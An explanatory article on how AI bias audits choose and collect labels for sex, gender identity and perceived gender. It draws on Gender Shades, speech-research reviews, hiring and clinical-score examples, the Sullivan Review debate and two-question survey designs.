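# Sex, gender identity and binary labels in studies of AI bias

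## What sex, gender identity and perceived gender mean in an AI bias study

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's errors or outputs differ between groups of people. Auditors have tested face recognition, hiring software, speech recognition and chatbots, most often comparing men and women. The comparison needs a label for every person in the data. That label could record the person's biology, the person's own sense of being a man or a woman, or the impression the person makes on others. For most people the three agree. When they don't, the result can depend on which one the auditor used, and many published studies don't report this.

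*Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a study of voice AI, reports its user survey by sex and its voice recordings by speakers' self-reported gender. A reader who wants to connect the two must first work out whether "women" means the same thing in both.

### What an audit measures

Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, writes that fairness evaluations usually measure the difference in outcomes between groups, such as men and women. For example, an auditor checking whether a dictation program works equally well for both might play it recordings from 100 speakers in each group and count the words it gets wrong.

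| Label | Words spoken | Words transcribed wrongly | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% |
| Male | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |

The disparity, meaning the measured difference between the groups, is 4 percentage points, and the program makes one and a half times as many mistakes for the first group. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, calls this kind of harm a service disparity, in which the system works markedly less well for some people, who lose time repeating themselves or give up on it. An audit can also compare outputs, such as the jobs a chatbot suggests to each group, in the same way.

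The table doesn't show why a speaker was labelled "female". She may have ticked a box when she signed up, somebody may have copied the entry from her passport, or an annotator may have listened to the clip and typed "female". If a speaker is moved to the other row, her errors are counted there instead, so both error rates can change.

### Three variables that usually agree

Sex is a person's male or female biology: chromosomes, reproductive organs, hormones and the traits they shape. Audit datasets seldom contain any of this directly. They usually contain an entry made at birth or shown on a document. Some writers describe sex as "assigned" at birth and others as "observed"; "recorded" describes the data field and is neutral between the two.

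Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) say in *Beyond the Binary* that the only way to know it is to ask the person. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at birth, and a cisgender person's matches it. A nonbinary person's gender identity is not simply man or woman.

Perceived gender is the gender that a listener, a viewer or a machine attributes to someone from cues. According to research summarised in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), people use cues from the voice, the shape of the face and the way a body moves, in systematic ways that vary with context. Unlike sex and gender identity, perceived gender requires an observer, and two listeners can disagree about the same clip without either having misheard it. Perceived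 gender also differs from gender expression, which is how masculine or feminine a person's presentation is. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) lists gender expression separately from both sex and gender.

Three invented examples show that a person's sex, gender identity and perceived gender may not match. Anna is a cisgender woman with an unusually low voice. Bea is a transgender woman who has worked with a voice coach. Casey is nonbinary, was recorded male at birth, and has never tried to change a deep voice.

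| Person | Sex recorded at birth | Gender identity | Perceived gender on the telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Female | Woman | Often a man |
| Bea | Male | Woman | Usually a woman |
| Casey | Male | Nonbinary | Usually a man |

The female row of the audit would include only Anna if people were sorted by recorded sex, Anna and Bea if they were sorted by gender identity, and only Bea if they were sorted by perceived gender. Sorting by gender identity would also leave Casey without a row.

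Some people reserve the word "woman" for those who are female by sex, and would say that Bea's identity does not change which group she belongs to. Others hold that her identity makes her a woman. The table does not depend on which view is right, because both sides can agree on what is in her birth record, what she answers when asked, and what a stranger hears.

Bea's case also shows why it is hard to determine any of the three from a voice. Testosterone at puberty tends to lengthen and thicken the vocal folds, which lowers the voice. Sanchez and colleagues point out that most cisgender men, some trans women, many trans men and many nonbinary people have gone through that puberty. Coaching or hormone therapy can later change a voice considerably, and *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) adds that some speakers sound different depending on whether they are talking to people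 inside or outside their own community. Recordings of Bea from before and after her coaching might get different perceived gender labels, even though her gender identity and birth record stayed the same.

*A Cracked Mirror* (2026) asked participants for their gender and compared the answers with the sex on file at Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. The two matched for 1,013 of the 1,047 people with both entries (96.75%). Of the other 34, 24 had chosen a category other than male or female, which Prolific's sex field did not reflect, and 10 had given the opposite answer. Those ten may be transgender, or some may have clicked the wrong box; the two fields alone aren't enough to tell. With a mismatch of about 3%, swapping one variable for the other will usually have little effect on a large gap between averages in a sample like this one, but it matters a great deal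 for questions about the 34 people whose entries differ.

### Intersex variations and the number of sexes

Intersex variations are differences in chromosomes, gonads, hormones or genitals that do not fit the typical male or female pattern. For example, a person with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes and internal testes, but her cells do not respond to testosterone. She is born with female-looking genitals and is recorded as female, and her voice does not break at puberty. An auditor would label her "male" based on her chromosomes, but probably "female" based on her birth record or voice alone.

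Nobody in the scientific dispute denies that such people exist. The disagreement is over what the word "sex" picks out.

On one view, "sex" refers to a reproductive role. The biologist Colin Wright (2025), in *Why There Are Exactly Two Sexes*, argues that in every species with two types of reproductive cell, males and females are defined by which type they have the biological function to produce. On his account, chromosomes and body shape correlate with sex but do not define it. There is no third sex because there is no third type of cell besides eggs and sperm, and an intersex condition is a variation in how a male or female body develops. Richard Dawkins, in *Denying that sex is binary*, argues that if sex is binary in the rest of the animal and plant kingdoms, anyone who makes humans an exception should explain when in human evolution it stopped being so.

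On the opposing view, sex is a bundle of traits. *Sex and Gender in the Computer Graphics Research Literature* (Dodik, Sellán and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a combination of chromosomal, hormonal, reproductive and other classifications, which usually line up but cannot be assigned in a binary way to about one person in 50. By this account, gametes are one trait among several, and defining sex by them alone is a choice that may suit a comparison between species better than a description of an individual patient. The woman with androgen insensitivity would be male in some respects and female in others, whereas under the gamete definition her testes would decide her sex. The figure of one in 50, which Dodik and colleagues take from a paper published in 2000, depends heavily on which conditions are included. Counting only people whose bodies are hard to classify at birth gives a far smaller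 number.

The dispute became public in February 2025, when the presidents of three American societies for evolutionary biology wrote to President Trump and Congress to object to his executive order on "restoring biological truth". Luana Maroja, a biologist at Williams College, then organised a reply, which the website Why Evolution Is True published as *Our updated letter to the three ecology/evolution societies* (2025). Its signers called Trump's executive orders misleading but also rejected what the societies' presidents had said about the sex binary, so a person's view of the biology does not reveal their view of the policy. The societies later retracted their letter. Also in February 2025, Maurine Neiman, who studies the biology of reproduction at the University of Iowa, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that scientists were "in wide agreement" that sex is much more complicated than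 a simple binary. The reply and the retraction suggest that scientists agree less widely than that, though they hardly show that Wright's definition is generally accepted.

The choice between these definitions affects an audit less than one might expect, because speech datasets do not record gametes. Many biologists can't observe gametes in the animals they study either, so they rely on other traits. Both camps would therefore use the same column of recorded sex, but they would disagree about whether two values are enough. The first camp would treat an intersex person's entry as possibly mistaken, while the second would treat the column as incomplete. Neither definition determines anyone's gender identity.

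### How *Gender Shades* made its labels

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known audits in the field, used neither sex nor gender identity. It tested commercial gender classifiers, which are programs that label a photograph of a face "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that overall accuracy figures hid large differences between groups. The existing test sets were poorly suited to revealing such differences, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

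Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the number of women in parliament and the range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned the final skin type labels, using a six-point medical scale. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labeled gender from the member's name, any gendered title such as Mr or Ms, and the photograph. In the paper, "female" and "male" therefore mean people "perceived as women or men". Buolamwini and Gebru noted that two categories do not capture the complexities of gender or address transgender identities. They also noted that none of the companies documented whether its product was meant to detect biological sex or gender identity.

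In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

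A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought all three products fairly good. Image quality could have explained the pattern, since the European portraits tended to be sharper, so *Gender Shades* repeated the analysis on only the South African members, whose photographs were more uniform. The pattern held, and everyone Microsoft's product misclassified in that subset was a darker-skinned woman.

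These figures measure how often the software disagreed with a few annotators, who could use each person's name and title as well as their face. Faulty labels could explain the gap only if the annotators had mislabeled somewhere between a fifth and a third of the darker-skinned women and almost none of the lighter-skinned men, which is not believable for public figures with official titles. The finding is therefore reliable for the groups it names, but it gives no error rate for transgender or nonbinary people, because the labels could not identify them. Critics have also argued at length about whether anyone should build such classifiers at all, which is a separate question.

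### How speech researchers use the words

*Gender Shades* stated what its labels meant, but speech research has mostly not done so, judging by a review Sanchez and colleagues made of papers from Interspeech, the annual conference of the International Speech Communication Association. They searched its archive for papers from 2013 to 2023 with the keywords "gender" and "sex", and excluded those that were off topic or mentioned the words only to describe how they had matched their data. That left 107 papers, a small number for a conference that accepted more than 750 a year in the middle of the period. They read each one in full and asked four questions about it.

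| Question | Yes | No | Partly or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper define gender or sex? | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Does its definition go beyond two categories? | 9 | 92 | 6 |
| Does it mention perceived gender? | 16 | 88 | 3 |
| Does it separate sex from gender? | 14 | 86 | 7 |

Of the papers, 74% gave no definition, 86% used only two categories and 80% did not separate sex from gender. These practices had begun to improve by 2023, but most papers that year still gave no definition.

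The reviewers' second question reflects their belief that neither sex nor gender is binary. Someone who accepts Wright's definition would see nothing wrong with a study of throat anatomy that sorts people into two sexes. The missing definitions are harder to defend, whatever one believes about sex and gender. One paper in the set states that the length of the vocal tract "depends on the speaker's gender", which is ordinary anatomy if "gender" means sex but false if it means identity. Another reports its participants as "34 male, 35 female, 17 transgender". Because a transgender person is usually a man or a woman, readers can't tell how many men and women took part.

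Datasets are a major reason that studies of AI bias use only two gender categories. Sanchez and colleagues found that several papers treated gender as binary because their datasets already did, and the available datasets have not improved much. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) examined six English speech collections that researchers are likely to use for fairness tests. Three offered only male and female labels. Across all six, the share of speakers with any other label ranged from zero to 1.4%, too few to measure disparities reliably.

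A newer literature review by Ghosh and Wilson (2025), *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, covers AI bias in general, not just speech. They reviewed 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years. Of the 151 that dealt with gender bias, 138 (91%) used only two categories, a slightly higher share than at Interspeech. Researchers named this restriction as a limitation in 114 of the 138 papers, and often explained that the labelled datasets had only two values. Dodik and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer graphics, where all 64 papers that used sex or gender as a variable treated it as binary.

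That kind of limitation paragraph still doesn't tell a reader which variable the two values stand for. A short explanation can fix this. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), language models guessed who had written a piece of text. Before giving its first result, the paper explains that "gender" means the category the model attributes to an imagined writer. It also says that the study does not measure sex and therefore avoids "male" and "female".

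## Choosing the variable that fits the suspected bias

An auditor can choose between sex, gender identity and perceived gender by first specifying the suspected harm, such as a dictation program making more mistakes for some people or a hiring program rejecting more of them. The auditor then works out how the system could come to treat people differently, given the information it receives, and records the variable that plays a part in that process.

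A dictation program receives only sound, so a speaker's sex recorded at birth or gender identity can affect its error rate only through how the speaker sounds or what the speaker says. Auditors often suspect more than one source of bias, and recording a variable for each is worthwhile because the results can show which source matters.

### A speech recogniser that mishears high voices

Suppose that the dictation program in the earlier example, which got 12% of women's words wrong and 8% of men's, had learned mostly from recordings of deep voices. The suspected path runs through pitch, which an auditor can measure directly from the recordings. Splitting the same 200 speakers by pitch might give these invented results:

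| Voices | Women | Men | Error rate for women | Error rate for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-pitched | 90 | 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Lower-pitched | 10 | 90 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 12% | 8% |

The error rate is the same for women and men with similarly pitched voices, so pitch accounts for the whole 4-point gap between women and men. The gap between high and low voices is larger, at 5 percentage points, because some women have low voices and some men have high ones. If the system had made more errors for women than for men at the same pitch, the auditor would have to look for another cause, such as resonance or vocabulary.

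Recorded sex would capture most of this pattern, since male puberty lowers the voice. But it would not account for Anna, the cisgender woman whose low voice the program understands well, and it would group Bea, the transgender woman who has worked with a voice coach, with the men. Gender identity would group Bea with the women, which probably suits her voice, but it would also put a transgender woman who has had no coaching in that group. Perceived gender comes closest of the three, because listeners rely partly on pitch, though it reduces a continuous quantity to two labels.

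Pitch explains these errors best, but the auditor also needs to report sex or gender identity to show who is affected. A company told only that its product works poorly for high voices might not realise that 90 of the 100 people affected were women.

### A hiring tool that reads names

A program that screens job applications usually sees a name, and it may have learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men's names. Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* that the relevant variable is the gender a reader perceives from the name. For an interview, it would be the gender an interviewer perceives from the applicant's appearance. Their example is a cisgender woman called Alex, whom people might take for a man on paper and for a woman in person. Strangers on the telephone often take another woman, Anna,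 for a man, but they would recognize her as a woman from her name.

Perceived gender also depends on who is reading. "Juan" is a man's name to a Spanish speaker, but it is also the romanized form of a character common in Chinese women's names. Dong and Wang therefore suggest asking recruiters what gender they perceive from names or résumés, since a general list of names may reflect a different population.

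Recorded sex would put Bea among the men, although a tool that reads her name would probably treat her as a woman. Gender identity would put her among the women but would miss what happens to Alex. Gender perceived from the name covers both cases but misses other differences between women's and men's applications. For example, a tool might mark applicants down for a two-year career break, regardless of their names. If most breaks follow childbirth, the resulting disparity stems from sex. If most are for childcare, it stems from a social role usually associated with being a woman, and an adoptive mother would be affected too. An auditor with only name-based labels would detect part of that disparity but could not explain it.

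An auditor who only wants to know whether the name matters can submit the same application twice with different names, without labelling the applicants. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made this design well known with a 2004 paper on racial discrimination, for which they sent invented résumés to real employers. The auditor still has to decide which names readers will take for a man's or a woman's.

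### A clinical risk score

Doctors use the CHA2DS2-VASc score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The score adds a point if the patient is female, and the total can affect whether the patient gets a drug to prevent blood clots. If the score works badly for some people, an auditor has to find out what "female" meant in the data behind it and decide how to group patients when comparing its errors.

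The meaning of the "sex" field in a health record is often unclear. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, point out that it may hold the sex recorded at birth, a marker used for billing, or the patient's gender identity. Some transgender patients changed the field because they hoped doctors would treat them with more respect. Albert and Delano call the failure to work out what the field means "sex confusion". None of the machine learning papers they found that used health records discussed how the sex data was gathered or what it meant.

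Even when a patient's recorded sex is correct, doctors can infer less about the patient's body from it than they may assume. Women before and after menopause both have an "F" in their records, but their oestrogen levels differ. Recorded sex captures average differences between male and female bodies but misses variation within each sex, including the effects of hormone therapy or surgery. Gender identity may capture some of the social conditions that affect health but is a poor guide to organs or hormones. Perceived gender would matter if staff took a patient's pain less seriously because they saw her as a woman. They could then miss a diagnosis, and that error would enter the data used to build the score.

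These variables are easily confused. Albert and Delano describe a Spanish study of COVID-19 that seems to have taken patients' sex from hospital records. The researchers considered both ovarian hormones and women's greater caring responsibilities as possible explanations for the results. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but one concerns bodies and the other social roles, and researchers cannot tell which is correct from a single column of M and F.

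Two recent reviews examined how often sex or gender is used in MDCalc, a large online collection of clinical calculators. *The extent of gender/sex variables included in clinical algorithms across medical specialties* (Davis, Danielsen and colleagues, 2026) covered 602 tools and found that 112 (18.6%) used sex or gender. Some of the 112 used the variable to change the score directly, while others used it to interpret another input. Fewer than half came with text justifying the variable when they were first developed, and developers had updated only five since then. Albert and Delano, who were already critical of the practice, are among the paper's authors.

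Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, found a lower share. Of the 821 MDCalc tools they screened in May 2025, 84 (10.2%) had a sex or gender input. They looked for an input labelled as sex or gender, or one with categories such as male and female, which may explain part of the difference if Davis and colleagues also counted less visible uses. All 84 tools offered only two categories. In 16 of them, the label and the categories did not match by the reviewers' definition, usually because the tool asked for "gender" and offered "male" and "female". Many people use sex and gender terms interchangeably, so this mismatch alone doesn't show that a score gives wrong results. A greater concern is that 55 of the 70 source papers that reported sex or gender had taken it from health records, where its meaning may be uncertain.

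A missing justification doesn't prove that the sex variable is useless. Developers may include sex simply because it improves predictions, and a good predictor need not be a cause. In *Sex in the medical machine*, Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025) studied three approaches to Alzheimer's disease that used separate models for each sex. They argue that people are likely to read such models as evidence of biological causes, even when the developers make no causal claim, and then overlook social explanations. Developers could reduce that risk by stating which trait they think the sex variable stands for, or that nobody knows.

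### A survey of users' attitudes

Suppose a company asks people whether they trust its voice assistant, and women report less trust than men. The difference in this case comes from the respondents' own experiences. The assistant may mishear them because of the pitch of their voices. Years of being treated as women may have made them more cautious about technology companies. Transgender respondents may worry that the assistant will address them as the wrong gender.

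Robyn Norton, co-founder of the George Institute for Global Health, says in Times Higher Education's *‘Prioritisation of gender identity’ exacerbates ‘female data gap’* (2025) that sex is key to research on biological influences on health, while gender should be the focus for sociocultural ones. She adds that the two often interact. Her rule would suggest asking about gender in an attitude survey, but "gender" in this sense is wider than gender identity. Parents and teachers bring up most girls as girls because they know each child's sex, long before anyone asks how the child identifies.

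Recorded sex would therefore capture much of a respondent's upbringing but miss how a transgender person lives now. Gender identity would help explain worries about being misgendered, but it may not reflect how strangers treat someone. Perceived gender is awkward to measure in an online survey because nobody sees the respondent, so the company would have to ask how others usually see them. Guessing respondents' gender from their typed answers would add a variable that plays no part in any of these explanations. Asking about both sex and gender identity, with a separate question about bad experiences with voice assistants, would let the company compare the explanations.

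### Recording sex or gender identity by default

An auditor who suspects a particular bias can match the variable to the path by which that bias would arise. But organisations collect most data before anyone knows what questions it will be used to answer, so they need a default, and people disagree most sharply about what it should be.

*Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender* (Sullivan, 2025) makes the most detailed case for using sex as the variable. The UK government commissioned it from Alice Sullivan, a professor at University College London. Her team examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and data policies and concluded that "sex" no longer had a stable meaning in official data. She recommends that researchers working for government record sex at birth by default and ask about transgender identity in a separate question.

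Sullivan's main argument is that sex at birth means the same thing in every year and country, while legal definitions and the use of the word "gender" change. If half of a hospital's records switch from sex to gender identity, a researcher comparing this year's figures with those from ten years ago can't be sure that a change in the gap between women and men is real. Sullivan also argues that mixed data fails transgender people, because nobody can track their outcomes if the records don't show who is transgender. British equality law protects sex and gender reassignment as separate characteristics, and a question that mixes them doesn't identify either one.

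She also points out a problem for regression, a common method for estimating how much each of several variables contributes to an outcome. If researchers include both recorded sex and a question that mixes sex with gender identity, the two answers will be the same for nearly everyone, and only the people whose answers differ can help separate the two effects. In the Prolific sample described earlier, that was 34 people out of 1,047. Sullivan's solution of asking about transgender identity separately works better because that answer doesn't closely track sex. A gender identity question that most people answer with "man" or "woman" would bring the problem back, however well it was worded.

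Munzer, Jameson and colleagues reach a similar position in *Sex and Gender Identity*, drawing on the experience of research participants and advocates for women's health. They argue that medicine has long neglected women, and that studies which record gender identity instead of sex add to this "female data gap". Co-author Karleen Gribble told Times Higher Education that a few wrong entries can seriously skew the data when an outcome is rare in only one sex. Suppose a condition affects 5% of males and 0.05% of females. If 1% of the people recorded as female are male, the apparent female rate doubles to about 0.1%. In the dictation example, the same 1% would lower the error rate for women only from 12% to 11.96%. Gribble's argument is therefore strong for some medical conditions but weak for most audits of average error rates.

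The University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) describes a published critique of Sullivan by the geographers Jay Todd and Felicity Callard. They argue that compulsory recording of birth sex conflicts with researchers' duty to respect participants' autonomy. They also say that a strict binary cannot properly account for people whose sex characteristics or gender do not fit it, and could harm some patients. Keyne Walker of TransActual, a campaign group, told Personnel Today that the measures would make the data "far less reliable". That could happen if transgender people skipped the question or answered with their gender identity.

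Some of these objections apply only to part of Sullivan's proposal. She would let people decline to give their sex in many surveys, though perhaps not in medical or safeguarding records. She also wants more data on transgender people and would let organisations store a person's preferred name and title separately. The objection about autonomy remains, because someone who regards their birth sex as private, or as a false description of who they are, must still disclose it, refuse, or give another answer.

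Universities have often preferred to ask for gender rather than sex by default. The Australian National University's *Collecting gender, sex and sexuality information* tells researchers that in most cases they need only gender information, and cites a privacy principle that they should collect only what they need. Guidance from Western Sydney University treats sex as something that particular projects require, such as medical ones. On this view, researchers running a survey about a voice assistant have no reason to ask for participants' sex at birth.

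There is also a moral argument for this default. Dong and Wang hold that people have authority over their own gender, and that putting other definitions first can exclude transgender women from the category of women. Those who define "woman" by sex reject this premise, and Madeleine Munzer told Times Higher Education that many study participants reject the concept of gender identity because they think it ties womanhood to stereotypes. Some women withdraw from studies that overlook their sex. Each default therefore risks losing some participants, and neither side gives figures to show which loss is larger.

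In its example, the Australian National University suggests asking for gender with the options "male", "female", a term of the person's choice, or no answer. Many people will answer with their sex and others with their gender identity, so the column will mix the two, which Sullivan warns about.

For a dataset with many possible uses, asking about both sex and transgender identity gives auditors the most information, provided that people can decline to answer and the organisation can keep the answers safe. The privacy argument for asking less is stronger in a small study with one clear purpose. Neither approach records whether a recruiter read a name as male or female.

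### Recording perceived gender, or the trait itself

Dong and Wang take their approach from Alex Hanna and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that the right definition of race depends on what it is used for. Perceived race matters for racial profiling, because police officers act on what they see, while self-identified race is better suited to public health statistics. Dong and Wang apply the same reasoning to gender. If a man harasses a nonbinary person in the street because he takes them for a woman, a dataset organised by gender identity would not count the incident as harassment of someone perceived as a woman.

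People who favour recording sex can accept much of this. They might say that the harasser perceives the person's sex, and that a recruiter who worries about maternity leave is also thinking about a female body. The observer would give the same label either way, so an auditor doesn't have to decide which description is better. Dong and Wang go further, saying that a machine may sometimes estimate the label for such audits even though they consider doing so illegitimate, which raises separate ethical questions.

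The approach works less well when no single person makes the decision. Dong and Wang say that gender identity is the right variable for measuring the wage gap, but their own rule doesn't clearly support that choice. Wages depend on how managers perceive people, who gives birth and who cares for children, so someone could defend any of the three variables. The approach is also hard to apply to software. A hiring model may respond to combinations of words that no recruiter would notice, and calling this "perceived gender" assumes that the model sorts people roughly as humans do. An auditor can test that assumption by changing an applicant's name and checking whether the output changes.

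Perceived gender can also miss prejudice against people who depart from gender norms, as Dong and Wang acknowledge. Following the writer Julia Serano, they distinguish this prejudice from sexism against women and femininity. If a company rejects Bea because it has learned that she is transgender, an auditor who knows only that the recruiter perceived her as a woman will miss the reason. The auditor would also need to know that she is transgender and that the recruiter knew it.

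A more radical answer is to replace all three variables with the trait that causes the difference. Richardson (2022), in *Sex Contextualism*, argues that what counts as "sex" in a biomedical experiment, and whether it matters at all, depends on what the researchers are studying. In her best example, researchers at the University of Alabama found that female mice survived infected wounds without treatment. When they repeated the experiment, all the untreated females died of the infection. The first group had been at the point in their cycle when oestrogen peaks, and the second at a point when it is low. Sorting the mice by sex would have missed this, because the females belonged in two different groups. The researchers then proposed oestrogen injections for wounded soldiers of either sex.

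Richardson compares sex with age. Everybody has a year of birth, but a doctor may care more about the condition of a patient's heart, which can be "older" or "younger" than the patient. Richardson doesn't deny that sex is real or that comparing males with females is sometimes the right design. The philosopher Aja Watkins, writing with a colleague, takes seriously a stronger position called sex eliminativism, the view that science might not need a concept of biological sex. The case for measuring traits doesn't depend on eliminativism. Colin Wright, who defines sex by gametes, could agree that oestrogen is the relevant variable for these wounds.

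Albert and Delano make a related proposal for hospitals. They criticise "sex obsession", the habit of treating sex at birth as the most relevant fact in most studies, and discuss organ inventories, which list the organs a patient has. Sullivan warns that changing the sex marker on a patient's record can put their screening at risk. A transgender man who has a cervix, for example, might not get an invitation to cervical screening once his record says "male". An organ inventory would fix this, and would also prevent pointless reminders to women who have had their cervix removed. But somebody has to keep the inventory accurate, whereas health records almost always record sex already.

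Audits have the same practical problem. Pitch is easy to measure from a recording, but few datasets contain hormone levels, and an auditor can't measure the right trait before knowing what it is. Recorded sex is useful at that stage because it stands in for many traits. The Alabama researchers noticed the role of oestrogen while working with animals they had already sorted by sex. Ritz (2025) likewise accepts that comparing males with females helps identify health disparities, but warns against relying on the comparison uncritically. Auditors can reasonably use the broad category to look for a gap first, then measure traits to explain it.

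### Whether sex can be isolated as a cause

All these approaches assume that an auditor can pick out a variable and ask what difference it makes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this assumption fails for sex. They use "sex" to mean a social status that includes what people expect of those with male or female bodies, not just the biology.

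They criticize a common way of using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A standard example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared when researchers compared applicants to the same department, because women had applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. In the diagram, one arrow runs from sex directly to admission, and another runs from sex to choice of department and then to admission. Analysts often treat the direct arrow as discrimination. To measure it, they ask what would happen if everyone applied to the same department, such as mathematics, and the sex listed on each application were assigned at random.

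The calculation requires being able to change one arrow while leaving the rest alone, a property called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that social categories don't have it. They ask what it would mean to measure the effect of being Catholic apart from the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection. These things are part of what Catholicism is, so taking them away doesn't leave a purer version of being Catholic. Similarly, they say, the idea that mathematics is a male subject is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society.

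They support this with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but this would not worry us as sex discrimination does, because earlobes make no difference to how people's lives go. It would worry us in that way if people with attached earlobes had always been steered away from mathematics. The wider pattern makes the decision discriminatory, and calculating a "direct effect" is meant to remove that pattern.

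The hiring tool shows how far this argument reaches. Suppose an auditor submits identical applications under the names Emma and James, and the tool recommends these shares for interview:

| Application | Emma | James | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No career break | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Two-year break | 45% | 65% | 20 points |

The name has no single effect here. A career break may suggest children when it appears next to a woman's name, and travel or study next to a man's. This fits Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view that a category brings its social meaning with it. The test still gives good evidence that the tool treats the two names differently, because the auditor changed only the name and the recommendations changed. Causal models also allow an effect to be larger in some circumstances than in others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can alter a feature in an individual case,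 but they object to inferring that this isolates the category itself. The auditor should therefore report the effect of the name on these applications, without calling it the effect of sex.

The argument has more force against audits that compare only applicants with similar careers. A second tool might ignore names and recommend 70% of applicants without a career break and 40% of those with one. If a third of the men and two thirds of the women have taken a break, it will recommend 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Swapping names would not change its recommendations, and the 10-point gap would disappear once the auditor compared only applicants with similar careers. On the usual analysis, the tool has no direct bias. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would answer that being more likely to take breaks is part of women's social position, so adjusting for breaks removes some of what the audit was supposed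 to find.

An employer could reply that recent experience matters for the job and that the tool treats a man with the same break no differently. Others may reject the comparison with Catholicism because women would still be women in a society where fathers took all the parental leave. On that view, the breaks are an effect of social arrangements that an analyst can study separately. Choosing another variable won't settle whether penalising the breaks is fair, but an auditor can at least publish both the 10-point gap and the adjusted figure of zero, and say that career breaks account for the difference.

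## Getting the labels from people, records and annotators

After choosing a variable, an auditor can get each person's value from the person, from a record kept by someone else, or from annotators who listen to a clip or look at a photograph. These sources tend to supply different variables, even when all of them are labelled "gender". People can report both the sex recorded at their birth and their gender identity. A record contains whatever its keeper's rules allowed at the time, and annotators can supply only perceived gender.

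### Asking people two questions

Many forms have a single question, such as "Are you male or female?" Most people answer it without hesitation, because their sex and gender identity match. Anyone whose sex and gender identity differ has to guess which one the question is about, and the auditor can't tell from the answer which one they chose.

The usual remedy is to ask about sex and gender identity separately. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) recommended two questions to the US National Institutes of Health. The first, "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?", has the options "female" and "male". The second, "What is your current gender?", has the options "female", "male", "transgender" and a space for a different term. American Indian and Alaska Native respondents also see "Two-Spirit", an umbrella term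 for certain Indigenous identities. People can decline to answer either question.

The auditor then combines the two answers. Anna, Bea and Casey, the three invented speakers from earlier, might answer like this:

| Person | Sex at birth | Current gender | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Female | Female | Cisgender women |
| Bea | Male | Female | Transgender women |
| Casey | Male | A different term: "nonbinary" | Nonbinary people |

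Bea could instead have ticked "transgender". Because she may mark only one answer, the auditor would then know that she is transgender but not that she is a woman. The committee acknowledges this weakness.

Adding "transgender" as an option to a single male-or-female question misses people, though it is shorter than asking two questions. In the 2016 National Crime Victimization Survey, a large US government survey, only about half of the people counted as transgender from their answers to the two questions had chosen that word. The rest had given a gender that differed from their sex at birth, as Bea does in the table. In a clinical study that the National Academies committee cites, the proportion of patients identified as transgender men or women nearly doubled when two questions replaced a single question that relied on the word "transgender".

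A yes-or-no question, "Do you consider yourself transgender?", misses some of the same people, and the National Academies committee cites evidence that some cisgender people answer "yes" by mistake in online surveys. If a sample of 10,000 includes 50 transgender people, mistakes by 0.5% of the others would roughly double the count. Respondents can misunderstand two-question designs too, as the 2021 census of England and Wales later showed, so the exact wording matters.

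Survey designers once worried that asking about sex at birth and gender would offend people or make them quit the survey. In the 2016 crime survey, 1.3% of people left at least one of these questions unanswered, and in the 2020 General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, 0.3% did. Far more people refuse to state their income. When the General Social Survey asked the same people in 2018 and 2020, 99.4% reported the same sex at birth both times and 98.7% reported the same gender.

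Holtzman and Saperstein (2026), in *Formatting the two-step gender measure*, tested ways to format the questions on 2,402 LGBT adults and 1,491 adults from the general population. They recommend "woman" and "man" as answers to the gender question, instead of the committee's "female" and "male". Some people who call themselves women may read "female" as a question about their bodies and choose "none of these", which would group them with nonbinary respondents. They also recommend putting each question on a separate page in online surveys. The order of the answers made no measurable difference.

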